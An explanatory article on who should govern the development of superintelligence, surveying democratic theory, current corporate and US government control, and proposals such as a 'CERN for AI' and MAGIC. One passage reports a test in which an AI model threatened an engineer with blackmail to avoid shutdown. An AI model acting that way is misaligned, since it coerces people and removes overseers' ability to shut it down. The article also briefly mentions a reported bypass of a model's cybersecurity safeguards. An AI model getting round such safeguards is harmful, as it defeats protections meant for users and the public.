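# Developing superintelligence openly and jointly: who should have a say, and what has been tried

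## What is proposed, and who decides now

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The companies that hope to build it still describe it as a future technology. Some researchers, campaigners and company heads think that if anyone builds it, many parties should build or govern it together, in public view. They disagree about which parties should be involved and how much power each should have.

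### The terms, and a second meaning in Washington

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest, a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A program slightly better than the best mathematicians would not qualify, nor would one that was far better at mathematics but could not plan a business or persuade a jury.

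Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, a news explainer, places AGI between single-task systems and superintelligence. Many people in the field use the same order, but they disagree about how long the AGI stage would last. An AGI that could do AI research might improve its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and superintelligence could then follow quickly.

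The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. According to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers whatever an existing statute already counted as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* describes this as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set, a definition that includes spam filters.

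Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. In late November Trump wrote that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, would soon make the term mandatory. *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* (IBTimes UK) notes that he did not explain for whom. People who work in AI still use "superintelligence" to mean systems more capable than humans across every skill, according to The Week's press round-up, *'Artificial' or 'super'?*, but a federal paper on "super intelligence" from after September 2026 is probably about AI in general.

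### Where the proposal comes from

In his book, Bostrom also introduced the *common good principle*, under which whoever develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

Bostrom's case for collaboration began with the danger of a race, in which each developer gives up some safety for fear that another will finish first. When several teams are close together, taking time for precautions may let a rival pull ahead, so each team has a reason to skimp on them, and the team that skimps most improves its chance of winning. Teams that work together don't have this reason to skimp. They can also pool their ideas on how to control a superintelligence, and they have less cause to fight over the outcome. Bostrom also expected collaboration to spread the gains more widely.

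The principle leaves room for private profit. Bostrom suggested that a firm could satisfy it with a "windfall clause", under which shareholders would keep profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the firm would divide anything above that evenly among all people. He imagined that people and organisations in the field would first adopt the principle as a voluntary moral commitment, and that it would later be written into law and treaties once somebody had turned it into requirements that others could check.

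In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, brought together AI researchers, company heads, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar in California. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. One is that researchers and developers should foster a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. Another, on race avoidance, is that teams should actively cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. The last is close to Bostrom's wording, but adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, were among the signatories.

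Neither text provides a means of enforcement. More importantly for the question of who should have a say, Bostrom and the Asilomar signatories specified whom superintelligence should benefit, but not who should decide whether and how to build it. A single company could sincerely accept the common good principle and still make every decision itself.

### Building together, common rules, and asking the public

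People who call for "collaborative" development can have different arrangements in mind. Some want the parties to build advanced AI together, usually through a joint project run by a single organisation that several states own or govern. Its members would share the laboratories, the computing power and the result.

Others would let developers stay separate and keep competing, but under common rules that they agree on. These would mainly be the *frontier developers*, the organisations that train the most capable AI models of the day. A typical rule sets a capability threshold, an agreed level of AI ability beyond which further development requires proof of safeguards. Many proposals have an outside evaluator check that proof. This is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or inspects its practices. When governments, companies, researchers and civil society take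 part in such work together, it is called a *multi-stakeholder process*. A stakeholder is a person, group or institution with a claim to be heard in a decision, though people dispute what gives someone such a claim.

Collaboration can also mean asking the public. In a public consultation, ordinary people vote on, discuss or draft rules for AI through a structured process. An opinion poll does not count as one, because respondents only choose among answers the pollster wrote.

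An arrangement can have one of these features and lack the others. Several governments could run a joint project in secret without consulting the public. A company could invite thousands of people to help write rules for its chatbot while sharing nothing with its rivals and accepting no outside limits. Competing developers could agree on strict safety rules in private.

### Transparency, openness and their audiences

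"In public view" is also ambiguous, because it could mean transparency or openness. Transparency means disclosing facts about a system or its development. Openness means letting others use or copy the code, methods, data or weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. If a developer publishes them (*open weights*), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

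A developer can disclose a lot about its models without releasing their weights. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published unflattering findings about its own systems, including a test in which a model threatened an engineer with blackmail to avoid a shutdown, but it keeps the weights private. Another developer might release weights and disclose almost nothing about the training data or safety tests. Mistakes in disclosure are also easier to repair than mistakes in releasing weights, because a company can correct a false statement but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

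Transparency and openness can even conflict. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it described as the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI had carried out without substantial human intervention. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the company was scaring legislators with dubious studies so that they would regulate open-source models "out of existence".

Disclosure also affects different audiences differently. The public can use plain facts about what a system does and what has gone wrong to put pressure on a company or a legislature. Inspectors, whether officials or outside evaluators, need much more, including material that would be dangerous to publish. For example, to test whether a company has closed a loophole in its safeguards, an inspector needs the exact prompts that exploit it. A safety technique may help a rival take fewer risks, while a training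 method may help it catch up, and a single technical report can contain both. A developer that refuses to publish may therefore have a good reason to withhold something from rivals but not from inspectors.

### Who decides now

In an interview broadcast on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He gave his discomfort as a reason for regulation.

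The clip spread again on social media in November 2026, and a columnist in Townhall, a conservative American outlet, mistook it for a new interview. The columnist replied to Cooper that nobody elected these men and nobody should have, because they answer to the market, which punishes bad risks, and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build. The strength of that reply depends on how well the market and the government do those jobs.

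Formal power inside the companies lies with their boards, which are set up differently. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. Anthropic has given a trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, the power to choose most of its directors. OpenAI's board had a duty to a non-profit mission when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had full formal authority over the company but could not use it against the employees and the main investor together.

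Investors have more at stake each year. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* put Anthropic's value at $183 billion at the time of the interview, and Rogelberg reports that it had reached $380 billion by February 2026. On 1 June 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing. Amodei said in February that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which its safety work made harder to bear. The market therefore disciplines these companies, but largely on behalf of customers and shareholders, and the people who would suffer from an accident may be neither. The industry also spends money to influence how it is regulated. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political committee that favours AI safety rules, and investors in OpenAI back committees on the other side.

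CBS News observed that when the interview aired, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. With no such law in place, Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security on 2 June 2026 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Its stated method was to collaborate with private industry. Legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

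Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered that no foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 without an export licence. Amazon researchers had described a way round some of the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so this one directive led it to switch both models off for everyone in the world, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

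Company officials went to Washington to negotiate. Anthropic added a filter that, by its own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of test cases. Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter of 30 June, quoted in News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Many of these details come from small outlets that retell company statements and official letters, but *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the controls were lifted and that access returned from 1 July.

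For almost three weeks, one department and one company decided whether people in every country could use a leading AI model. Neither Congress nor any foreign government had a vote. The episode suggests that companies don't decide everything alone, but it is weak evidence that the public decides through its government, because the terms came out of private talks. American officials' authority is also limited. The directive did not cover Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that Anthropic said could find the same software flaws.

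Courts are a partial check on the government's power over AI companies. In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label officials generally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. An appeals court refused to suspend the label, but a federal judge in the other case paused it.

Since then the White House has taken a larger role. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Earlier, on 23 September, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation.

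### How close the developers think it is

The people with this power believe they have little time. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that AI systems could change the world fundamentally within two years, though his forecast did not depend on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. By November 2026 OpenAI was writing about how companies should behave "as we approach superintelligence". Late in 2026, after the American elections, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's choices over the next year would greatly affect the future.

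Such statements are evidence of what developers believe, or want others to believe, and all three companies gain when investors believe their products are the most important technology in history. According to Common Dreams, a progressive outlet that reported Wang's post, he was implicitly reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, which nobody had yet verified. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the danger was the people who control the software, so even on her view it matters who they are.

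### Five positions

Advocates of a single international project want several states to pool their scientists and computing power in one organisation that builds advanced AI under joint control. OpenAI, in its November 2026 statement, favours letting companies keep competing under common standards, with proof of safeguards at each capability threshold. Supporters of open models and publicly run projects want many groups, including universities and public bodies, to have the technology, so that no company or state controls it alone. The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Those who favour a national or closed project want one state, alone or with close allies, to build it first and under tight security, because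 they expect a hostile rival to build it otherwise.

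## Who has a claim to a say

Before a group can vote on anything, someone has to decide who belongs to it, and the group can't decide that by voting. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Their solutions, and others from business and diplomacy, differ on who would take part in a decision about superintelligence and how much power each participant would have.

### Being affected and being subject to power

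The most familiar basis for a claim is the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because, without one, they are likely to be subject to forces they hardly control.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the all-affected principle is circular. Which people a decision affects depends on what the deciders choose, and their choice depends on who they are. If a council rejects a dam that would have flooded a valley, the decision doesn't affect the people living there, so on the plain reading they had no claim to vote on it. Goodin concludes that the principle is coherent only if it covers everyone whom any possible outcome might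 affect, which means practically the whole world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose.

That objection matters less for superintelligence than for dams, because the developers of superintelligence expect it to change life everywhere. A chapter in *Empowering Affected Interests* adds that electorates used to be local because neighbours affected one another most, and that people now deal often and deeply with others far away. However, the principle doesn't rank people's claims. A nurse in Kenya and a shareholder in OpenAI both qualify, but that doesn't mean their claims should count equally.

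The *all-subjected principle* is stricter. It gives a say to the people whom a power can coerce. *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Miglino, 2021) restates the old idea behind it, that those who must obey a coercive rule should help make it. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) applies this idea to immigration. It argues that a state that keeps foreigners out by force coerces them as well as its citizens, so it owes both a justification, through institutions in which both can take part. Abizadeh therefore thinks that the *demos*, the people who should rule in a democracy, is in principle unbounded.

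The US directive that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models closely resembles the border in Abizadeh's argument, because it used legal force against people who had no say in the directive. The argument is harder to apply to a company that trains a model, because the company forces nobody to do anything. Customers can stop using the model, and people who never use it are at most affected by it.

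The strength of outsiders' claim to a say depends on how powerful superintelligence would be. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) describes scenarios in which whoever controls the first superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to determine the whole future. Everyone else would then be subject to that party. If these scenarios are realistic, people need a say before that power exists, because afterwards it would be too late to ask them. Otherwise, the all-subjected principle gives outsiders a good claim against governments but a much weaker one against companies.

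### Larger stakes and imposed risks

Even if everyone has some claim, some people have more to gain or lose than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". By stakes they mean how much the options differ in their effect on a person's flourishing, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough. On this view, equal votes suit general elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal.

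They support this with a short theorem. I(x) measures how well a person's interests fare under option x, and f is a concave function, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a vote between x and y, each person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If people vote for their own interests, x wins exactly when the sum of f(I) over the whole population is higher under x than under y.

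Suppose, for example, two people would each gain 1 from a decision and a third would lose 5. A simple majority would pass it by two votes to one, but the weighted vote, ignoring the extra weight for the badly off, would reject it by 5 to 2. The method also avoids cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it ranks all the options by a single number.

How much weight each person's vote should get depends on the two options being compared. If the choice is between building superintelligence and never building it, almost everyone alive has an enormous stake, and equal votes are a fair approximation. If the choice is between building it in ten years and in thirty, people's stakes differ more. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might soon lead to medicine that stops biological ageing, so an old person could die because of a delay, while a young person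 could still live long enough to benefit.

Whoever measures the stakes can largely decide the result, and every claimant has a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that the principle is hard to apply in full and offer it as a guideline. They also consider the objection that anyone who knew the stakes would already know the best decision and wouldn't need a vote, and reply that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. With superintelligence, though, people disagree about even the rough size of the stakes, because some expect extinction and others expect abundance. The principle is therefore more useful for spotting gross mismatches, such as a few investors having more say than a continent's population, than for calculating how many votes anyone should get.

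Exposure to a risk can also give someone a claim, even if the harm never happens. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk from superintelligence without agreeing to it, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things turn out well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk of harm itself, especially when they could not be compensated afterwards because they would be dead.

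This gives the girl a benefit but no influence. In a February 2026 column in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, Steven Boykey Sidley argues that the public is entitled to more. He quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that six people are deciding the future for eight billion without their consent. Harris also claims that the heads of the top laboratories privately put the chance of human extinction at 20 per cent and are willing to accept that risk. The figure is his own account of what they say. Patra and Upreti (2026) reach a similar conclusion without it in *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance*, arguing that private firms have the know-how while the public bears the risk.

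Taken literally, a right to refuse every imposed risk would let any pedestrian ban cars. But most people who bear the risks of traffic also drive or ride, laws limit the danger, and insurers pay for much of the damage. None of this is true of a risk of extinction. The girl would share in the benefits only if the gamble succeeded, and the people running it are badly placed to judge whether it is worth it for her. It is less clear how to ask her. Sidley wants a public vote but concedes that he has no idea what to put on the ballot.

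### Knowledge, contributions and the power to block

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because technical knowledge helps someone judge whether a plan will work, but gives no right to represent other people's interests. Experts may have more influence than others if they gain it by persuading voters with reasons and leave the voting to them.

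The obvious objection is that most voters can't follow the technical arguments about AI. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow better-informed people more power when everyone has the same interests and differs only in what they know. Whether a safeguard works comes close to meeting that condition, since almost everyone is better off with the right answer. But people's interests differ on how much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress, so an AI researcher's preference on that question deserves no more weight than a farmer's.

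People who live with a policy also learn things its designers don't know. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), a study of American anti-poverty programmes, describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed "consumer education" because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Patra and Upreti expect ordinary users of AI to likewise notice harms that developers miss, especially harms to linguistic and cultural groups the developers don't belong to.

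Investors claim a say because they fund the project. Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite shareholder voting in proportion to equity as an everyday example of their principle, and some plans for an international project would give states votes according to what they invest. But this gives wealthy investors power over people who never invested, even though those people could lose their lives and investors risk only their money. Investors can reply that nobody would fund a project without some control over it. That is a good argument for giving them a say in how the project spends money, but not in how much danger it imposes on others.

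In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) warns that the Global South may supply data, energy, minerals and customers while the gains go to the companies that control the infrastructure. If contributing earns a say, these contributions should count as well as money.

Finally, some parties get a say because they can wreck any agreement that leaves them out. A government might be able to build superintelligence alone, or cut off the supply of chips. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count threats, like bribes, as an illegitimate source of influence. A rule that gave seats to anyone who can do damage would also encourage others to gain that ability. But an agreement without such a government might fail to protect anyone, including people with much better moral claims. The power to block an agreement is therefore a reason to bargain with a party, though it doesn't show that the party deserves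 what it gets.

### Countries without a frontier developer, and workers

States without a frontier developer have strong claims to a say because they would be affected by superintelligence and bear its risks. Most have little expertise of their own and can't block anything. Exceptions include the Netherlands, which is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Poorer countries can also claim a say based on how much they stand to lose. Görgen expects AI to do the most harm to economies that export the services AI agents are learning to perform, while a handful of companies from two countries hold the computing infrastructure and collect the revenue. He describes American AI governance as having "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". A UN advisory body had already found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. In July 2026,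 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Görgen says has a Global South outlook.

Governments are the obvious choice to speak for these countries, but they don't always do it well. Officials negotiating for a mineral-exporting state may care more about export revenue than about the miners. Including unions or civil society groups in the delegation would help, though someone would have to decide which groups are representative.

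Workers have a large and uneven stake. Görgen cites a Stanford study which found that, in the American jobs most exposed to generative AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 16 per cent in relative terms, while experienced staff saw no such drop. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 per cent in an August 2026 update, although they found no widespread displacement. Trade unions could speak for workers, but they mostly represent people who already have jobs, and these figures suggest that the first people to lose out are those who were not hired.

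Workers have often won a say by threatening to strike, but AI that replaces their labour would weaken that threat. Bostrom and colleagues see a similar danger in politics, where automated security and surveillance could help a regime survive without public support. Workers therefore have a reason to seek formal rights while they can still bargain for them.

### Future generations and AI systems

People who don't exist yet can't vote or say what they want. The all-affected principle clearly covers them, because extinction would prevent their lives and a badly designed superintelligence could shape them for ever. But if power were exactly proportional to stakes, the living would have almost none. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support something like 10³⁵ human lives, so anyone appointed to vote on behalf of future people could outvote everyone alive.

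Brighouse and Fleurbaey start from a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be *represented* in proportion to their stakes. People who can represent themselves should do so, and the rest should be represented by whichever trustees are most likely to judge their interests correctly. For future generations, they favour the electorate as a whole over any special group such as parents. They think it would be insulting to design institutions on the assumption that childless people don't care about the future, and that the assumption might be self-fulfilling.

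This avoids the dictator, but today's voters may have interests in superintelligence that conflict with those of people born later. A living person may want it soon enough to benefit from it, while someone born in 300 years has far more at stake in whether the transition goes well than in whether it happens in 2030 or 2060. An independent guardian for future people, with a right to speak, publish objections or delay a decision, could press for caution without outvoting anyone.

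AI systems are in some ways a harder case. A developer has nearly complete power over a model, and models contribute a growing share of the work. But a decision can only wrong a being with interests, and nobody knows whether any AI system has them. Bostrom and colleagues note that it is unclear how sophisticated an artificial agent can become before it has morally relevant sentience. They also warn that a digital mind might suffer without a face or voice to show it. Even a mind as intelligent as a human's might have quite different interests, such as having no interest in being free.

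Votes for AI systems would create a further problem, because software is easy to copy. If each digital person had one vote, a system could multiply itself until its copies outnumbered the human electorate, and the copies would probably vote alike. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a democracy would have to choose one of three options:

- refuse equal votes to some persons, even digital minds equivalent to humans;
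- restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote;
- accept that voting power goes to whoever can and will pay to create more voters.

They suggest that voting rights could be inherited, so that an original and its copies share one vote. They report that the economist Robin Hanson proposes giving more weight to minds that run faster, which would remove the incentive to make many slow, cheap copies but would favour minds rich enough to buy fast computers.

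People can still protect AI systems from mistreatment without giving them a vote. In *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues go further. They propose global councils that would include indigenous communities and advocates for ecosystems, and they want decisions on AGI to consider possible artificial sentient life as well. They don't settle who could speak for it. A developer can train a model to express or deny almost any wish, so neither the developer nor the model's own statements would be reliable. A trustee would need access to the system and independence from the company that owns it.

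### One state, one vote or votes by population

The table shows the share of the vote each state would have under two simple rules if the world's governments voted on superintelligence. It uses mid-2025 populations from the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, a world total of 8.23 billion and the UN's 193 member states.

| State | Population | One state, one vote | Votes by population |
|---|---|---|---|
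| India | 1,464 million | 0.5% | 17.8% |
| China | 1,416 million | 0.5% | 17.2% |
| United States | 347 million | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Tuvalu | about 9,500 | 0.5% | 0.0001% |

If each state has one vote, a person in Tuvalu has about 154,000 times the weight of a person in India. If votes are allocated by population, that disparity disappears, but the seven most populous countries together hold just over half the votes and could outvote everyone else. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, would have less than a twentieth of the votes under either rule and would probably refuse to be bound by it.

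One compromise is to weight each country's delegate by the square root of its population. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Maaser and Napel, 2015) shows that this gives every individual equal influence if voters' preferences are independent of one another and follow the same distribution everywhere. India would then have about twice the weight of the United States, instead of the four times it would have if weights were proportional to population, and about 390 times that of Tuvalu. But if people in the same country tend to think alike, as they may well do about a technology their country leads in or lacks, the weights needed for equal influence quickly become much closer to proportional.

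All three rules also rely on the assumption that governments vote the way their people want. If votes were allocated by population, the Chinese government would cast 17 per cent of the world's votes on behalf of people who can't vote it out.

### Being consulted, voting and holding a veto

A party can take part in a decision without having any power over it. Arnstein, who had been the chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, ranked forms of participation on a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or "cure" them. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because officials may listen but keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

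Consultation fails when people can't change what is on offer. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked a mostly hostile crowd to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, and counted this as participation in a plan the residents had not helped to write. Arnstein also doubted surveys. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers they wanted small playgrounds, but most didn't know what else they could ask for, and might have answered differently if they had known free health insurance was an option. A company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave, but not whether it should build a more powerful one, gets answers limited in the same way.

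A vote gives people a share in the decision, but a minority can still lose every time, so a veto can be worth more than several seats. In Philadelphia a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the local policy committee, too few to carry a vote alone. It also won the right to keep any plan from going to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. Federal law, however, left the final veto with the council.

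Two parties could both demand a veto for every country and want opposite outcomes, because the effect of a veto depends on what is allowed when states don't agree. If companies may build superintelligence unless governments adopt a rule against it, any state can veto the rule, which helps the companies. If nobody may build it without permission, any state can veto the permission and prevent it from being built.

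Arnstein also recorded how people moved up the ladder. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities in the programme shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because angry residents had demanded it. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to organise a protest against the city's funding application. This suggests that parties with a good moral claim but no means of pressure can expect to be consulted at most.

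She didn't claim that the top of the ladder was always best. She took seriously the objections that community control costs more, fragments public services and lets new opportunists exploit the poor as earlier ones did. She also warned that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc, and that a real-world ladder might have 150 rungs.

### Whether the process can decide well and in time

A fair process can still lead to a disastrous decision. Bostrom and colleagues set out three tests for any process that governs the transition to superintelligence, without assuming a particular political ideology. The people in charge should have unusual wisdom and technical understanding, and be able to reason from first principles when old assumptions fail. They should be able to decide quickly and carry out decisions worldwide, much faster than states usually negotiate and ratify treaties. They should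 also be able to adapt laws and norms to new circumstances.

None of these tests requires broad participation. A wise and decisive dictator could pass them all, and the fairness requirements elsewhere in the paper mainly concern how people share the benefits. Participation can still help with the first test, as the Denver planners found, but it is harder to reconcile with the second. One government imposed and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models within a month, while 193 states could take years to agree on a definition.

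Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that consent and participation would keep their present value once superintelligence existed. If a system were a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, consent would be very weak evidence that a deal was fair. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. A superintelligence might also learn people's preferences by observing them, so voting would no longer be needed to reveal them. Participation would then be valuable only in itself, or perhaps, they add, it would be a custom that only makes outcomes worse.

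These doubts apply to a world that already has superintelligence, so they are no reason to leave people out of the decision to build it. If anything, they make that decision more important, since it may be the last one on which human consent means what it means now. A slow process can also pass the speed test if somebody can slow the technology down to match it. Any arrangement that gives most of the world a vote would probably need the power to do so.

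## One international project to build it

If several states owned a single project with a monopoly on advanced AI, they could slow its work whenever they needed time to decide. A company or state with close rivals can't do this without risking its lead. Supporters of a joint project see this control over the pace as its main advantage. They also expect it to spread the benefits more widely and to have more legitimacy than a project run by one government or firm.

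### Why one project might be safer

A race can end badly even if every developer tries to be careful, because developers disagree about what is safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious party determines the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With a single developer, it is 10 per cent. Real developers use similar methods and would make some of the same mistakes, so the true difference is probably smaller.

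Rendall and colleagues also expect a race between the United States and China to make war more likely, because a government may be quick to strike in a crisis if it fears its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. A project that included both countries would remove much of that fear, but one that left China out might increase it.

Extra time would be most useful once AI systems could do much of the research on their own successors. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that being able to pause for even a few months at that stage could be hugely valuable. A developer without competitors could also choose what to build first and ban some dangerous uses.

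Another argument is that a pooled effort would do better work. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage compares today's AI industry to a world where people put up buildings alone, without enough time or expertise, while award-winning architects warn that a construction mistake could kill everyone. He is not sure that pooling is the right overall plan, but thinks it deserves serious consideration.

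A joint project appeals to countries without a frontier developer because they would otherwise have little or no influence over how superintelligence is developed. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Other states have to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind. Joining would give them a share of the results and some say in how the project was run.

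The safety arguments depend much more on the project having a monopoly than on its ownership being shared. If other developers are allowed to continue, a joint project is one more competitor, and a capable one makes the race closer. Even a project owned by one country would end the race if everyone else stopped. Shared ownership could give other countries a reason to stop, and some protection from whoever ends up in control.

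### What a "CERN for AI" could mean

European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who suggested the idea at a summit there in 2017. According to Chatham House, the idea appeals because CERN's members pooled money and expertise to do science on a scale that none of them could have reached alone.

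Writers have since used the phrase without agreeing on the organisation's form, function or purpose, so RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts their proposals into five concepts. RAND proposes using Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy, to assess how valuable each concept would be and how hard it would be to set up. The five forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, the bargaining power of suppliers, and the bargaining power of buyers.

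Judging a public laboratory with a business tool raises questions that the comparison with CERN tends to hide. CERN has no commercial rivals because there is no market for discoveries in particle physics. An AI laboratory would compete with companies for researchers and for chips from a handful of suppliers. Its members could also buy a substitute from those companies, perhaps a better one, instead of waiting for the laboratory to build its own. A laboratory that only did safety research would face less of this competition than one that tried to train the best model in the world.

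The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* describes a European version. Its core mission would be to make AI trustworthy by pursuing several research approaches at once, and it would need €30–35 billion over three years to have competitive computing power. Public AI (2025) uses Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as its model instead of CERN, and proposes that middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea join Europe in a public-private frontier AI laboratory. Either project would add a developer without stopping the existing ones, so the case for them rests on better research and less dependence on foreign companies.

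### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a treaty that would give the consortium a monopoly on developing advanced AI from the start. Its members would forbid everyone else to develop it.

Members would enforce the ban by limiting the computing power used to train a model, because computing power is easier to detect than data or algorithms. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. Later they would also track advanced chips and withhold them from states that did not join or broke the rules.

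MAGIC's researchers would start from the largest models of the day, about the level of GPT-4, and look for designs that matched their abilities but were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable systems rather than try to build the most powerful model as soon as possible. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Copying such results costs almost nothing, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would share the profits.

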